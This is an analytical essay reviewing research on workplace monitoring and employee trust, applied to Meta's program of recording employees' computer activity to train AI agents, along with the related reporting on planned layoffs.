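The evidence from other experiments is more mixed. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, economists hired students to identify euro coins and monitored some of them for mistakes. Monitoring improved their work only when the penalties were harsh. It had no effect on theft (about 10% of all the students stole), but it made students less punctual whatever the penalties were. The economists thought the students were retaliating because they felt distrusted. The results suggest that monitoring one part of a job can make people careless about another.

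Some Meta employees resisted MCI itself by delaying installation of the software or finding ways to disable it. This looks like the resistance researchers describe, but there is no public evidence that recorded employees stole more or worked more slowly. The explanation based on distrust also fits MCI less well than it fits the coin experiment, because Meta was not checking its engineers for mistakes. According to Zuckerberg, it was recording them because they were unusually good at their jobs. The employees who protested mostly complained that Meta was exploiting them.

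### Surveillance by algorithms instead of people

At the all-hands meeting in April, Zuckerberg told employees that no human was watching what they did on their computers. The experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) give some reason to doubt that this reassured them.

Schlund and Zitek first asked 107 people to write about a time when a person had monitored and evaluated them and a time when AI had. Participants remembered having less autonomy under AI, with an average rating of 2.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.32 under a person. They also reported a stronger desire to resist under AI, for example by criticizing the system, gaming it or avoiding it.

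In the second experiment, 157 students met on video calls to think up ideas for a theme park. Some believed that a research assistant was monitoring them, while others believed that an AI system was. The AI system was actually an account labeled "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes. Those who believed that AI was monitoring them came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. Nearly 31% of them criticized the surveillance afterwards, compared with under 7% of the others.

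The human assistant had joined the call only briefly and spoken the message aloud, while the supposed AI had stayed in the call and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a third experiment with 117 participants, who still had fewer ideas under AI (6.2 on average) than under a person (7.7). Participants also felt less autonomy under AI, which seemed to explain why they criticized it more, but not why they had fewer ideas.

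Finally, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call center that analyzed a sample of their calls, varying who did the analysis and why.

| Who analyzes the calls, and why | Perceived autonomy (1 to 7) | Intention to quit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm, to evaluate the worker | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| A person, to evaluate the worker | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| An algorithm, to help the worker improve | 3.18 | 4.34 |
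| A person, to help the worker improve | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. When an algorithm analyzed the calls, changing the purpose from evaluating workers to helping them lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. When the purpose was evaluation, replacing the algorithm with a person lowered it by only 0.28 points, which could be due to chance. People felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person when the purpose was evaluation, but not when it was to help them.

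Even under the kindest version of surveillance, participants' average intention to quit stayed above the middle of the scale, though this may be partly because they had to imagine a call-center job. The four experiments compared kinds of surveillance, and none included a group without any, so they can't show how much harm surveillance itself does.

Schlund and Zitek suspected that people dislike evaluation by an algorithm because they expect it to misunderstand them. A person might realize that an engineer who hasn't typed for 20 minutes is thinking. Zuckerberg's assurance might have helped if Meta's employees believed that nobody would evaluate them, because that worry would then largely disappear. Employees who doubted this had still been told that a machine with no sense of context was recording their every click.

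### Purpose, notice and choice

The last of these experiments suggests that a better purpose makes monitoring more acceptable. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that suggest the same. When supervisors used monitoring to control people, performance fell and misconduct rose. The paper contrasts these supervisors with others who used the data for feedback meant to develop their employees' skills.

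The wider research is less clear. Siegel and colleagues could not estimate how monitoring meant to help employees affects satisfaction or stress, because they had too few studies of it. They could compare employers who said they monitored for performance with employers who gave no reason, but the differences were too small and uncertain to interpret. So there is some evidence that monitoring for a purpose employees like makes a difference, but little evidence that simply stating a purpose does.

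MCI's purpose also falls outside the usual categories, since Meta said it would not use the program to evaluate employees but wasn't offering to help them either. The company benefited, and employees might be worse off if the agents worked well enough. An experiment could test whether this matters to people by adding two versions to Schlund and Zitek's call-center scenario. In one, the employer would use the calls to train an AI model that assists workers, and in the other, a model that replaces them. If people reacted much worse to the second, that would suggest that Meta's employees objected less to the recording than to what the company planned to build with it.

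The evidence for notifying employees about monitoring is somewhat better. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes where employers monitored more transparently. Thiel and Bonner also cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%. This seems to be a relative increase. For example, if 30 employees in 100 accepted monitoring without an explanation, 51 would accept it with one, and nearly half would still object.

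The same article recommends giving employees a say in when monitoring is appropriate and then keeping to the agreed limits. *How users make online privacy decisions in work and personal contexts* also lists employee participation in reorganizations among the things that make an employer more trustworthy. The advice is sensible, but none of the experiments described here compared compulsory monitoring with monitoring that people could refuse. A voluntary program would also be hard to study fairly, because the people who join are the ones who mind monitoring least.

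### The evidence on trust itself

Siegel and colleagues left trust out of their meta-analysis because fewer studies had measured it. They noted that the omitted outcomes tend to correlate with those they included, which makes it plausible that monitoring lowers trust a little on average. However, their figures for stress and satisfaction don't measure the effect on trust.

Jansen et al. (2025) list "waning trust" among the harms that earlier studies linked to monitoring, along with weaker autonomy and less social support. They call the evidence that monitoring improves performance or productivity "mixed at best". A 2023 American Psychological Association survey found that monitored US workers were more likely than others to feel tense or stressed at work. Surveys like this cover people in real jobs, but they can't show how much of the difference monitoring causes, because unhappy employees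 may be quicker to notice monitoring and badly run companies may do more of it.

No published study seems to measure how employees' trust changes when their employer records them to train AI. The closest evidence is anecdotal. Bansal reports that former Oracle employees claim the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them. More than 600 of them signed a letter in April asking for better severance pay and longer healthcare coverage. Oracle did not respond to her request for comment. The Oracle case suggests that employees outside Meta feel similar resentment, but it doesn't show how common that resentment is.

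### How far the research fits MCI

Meta at first gave employees no way to opt out of the tracking. Schlund and Zitek measured autonomy with statements such as "The monitoring and evaluation by the [source] made me feel controlled", and found that people who felt less autonomy wanted to resist more. Meta employees who couldn't refuse or pause the recording would probably have agreed with that statement. The June concessions gave back a little control, and an opt-in program would give back much more. Schlund and Zitek varied the source and purpose of the monitoring, but not whether people could refuse it, so their studies give no estimate of how much an opt-out would have helped.

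Meta announced MCI openly, which is better than recording people secretly, but accounts of what it recorded changed, and employees learned about some of its scope only later. *Behind the good of digital tools for occupational safety and health*, a review of the ethics of workplace sensors, warns that workers who discover undisclosed uses of their data will trust their employer less. The warning is reasonable, but it rests on ethical arguments, and the review does not measure how much trust is lost. It also concerns new uses of the data, and nobody has shown that Meta used the recordings for anything except developing AI.

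None of the experiments included layoffs. The layoffs at Meta probably made a large difference, because a promise not to use data in appraisals reassures people less when their jobs are at risk. An engineer who expects to be judged soon may treat any record of her work as a possible evaluation, whatever the company says. If so, the results on monitoring for evaluation would apply to MCI better than its official purpose suggests. This is a guess, however, and researchers would need to test it.

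One way Thiel and Bonner's experiment made people feel unfairly treated was by breaking a promise of a cash reward, which is the closest parallel to a broken security promise. But a few dollars are much less personal than a private conversation. The participants also knew they hadn't received the money, whereas Meta's employees learned only that colleagues could have read their messages. The exposure would probably damage trust in Meta's ability more than trust in its intentions, since nobody suggested that the company made the tables accessible on purpose.

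Meta's program also has points in its favor. It recorded company laptops, where employees generally expect less privacy than on their own devices. Meta told employees the purpose on the first day and never changed it. Experiments on training agents with human recordings show that Meta had a real need for the data. It also offered several of the protections that the research favors, including a promise not to use the data to evaluate employees. Most of the evidence above would weigh more heavily against a company that used similar software to rank employees by keystroke counts.

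Thiel and Bonner's article recommends that employers give people access to their own data. Meta said that one of its privacy measures, "dissociating" the data, made this impossible. Employees therefore couldn't check what the software had recorded about them and had to rely on trust.

### Trust and morale at Meta

Nobody appears to have published measurements of employees' trust in Meta from before and after MCI. Meta has long surveyed its staff, so it may well have relevant figures.

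The public evidence is about morale instead. Bada's *Project OT* (2026) describes internal documents, seen by Reuters, that depict morale falling sharply. According to Bansal, an employee drafted into AI work asked in an internal chat, "can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?" Another posted a meme on an internal forum that read "0 days since our last nonsense", as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports. These are signs of anger and exhaustion, and trust has probably suffered too. But employees can be miserable about layoffs and still believe what the company says about data security.

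The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) adds a reason for distrust that employees could not have known about in April. According to the passages quoted in Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up a plan in January called Project OT (Organization Transformation). AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and many teams would shrink by as much as 60% through layoffs and transfers. Meta planned one round of cuts for May and another for November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first round, Zuckerberg changed his mind, and Meta stopped planning the second.

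By then employees were "in open revolt", Reuters reported, and convinced that Meta's AI projects were partly meant to replace them. The plan shows that they had good reason to think so. It doesn't show that Meta started MCI to carry out Project OT, and Bosworth had told employees in April that he expected agents to do most of the work. But he made this sound distant, while the executives had already discussed dates. An employee deciding whether Meta's leaders had her interests at heart could easily care more about their silence on those dates than about anything in the log files.

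Meta could still estimate how much MCI itself contributed to any loss of trust if it surveyed employees in both the US and Britain before April. The layoffs and the push for AI affected the whole company, but only US employees had the recording software. In an invented example, average trust on a seven-point scale falls from 4.8 to 3.9 in the US and from 4.7 to 4.1 in Britain. The British drop of 0.6 would roughly measure the effect of everything else that happened that spring, leaving 0.3 of the American drop as the estimate for MCI. This method would probably understate MCI's effect, because British employees also feared the program and began to organize a union over it.
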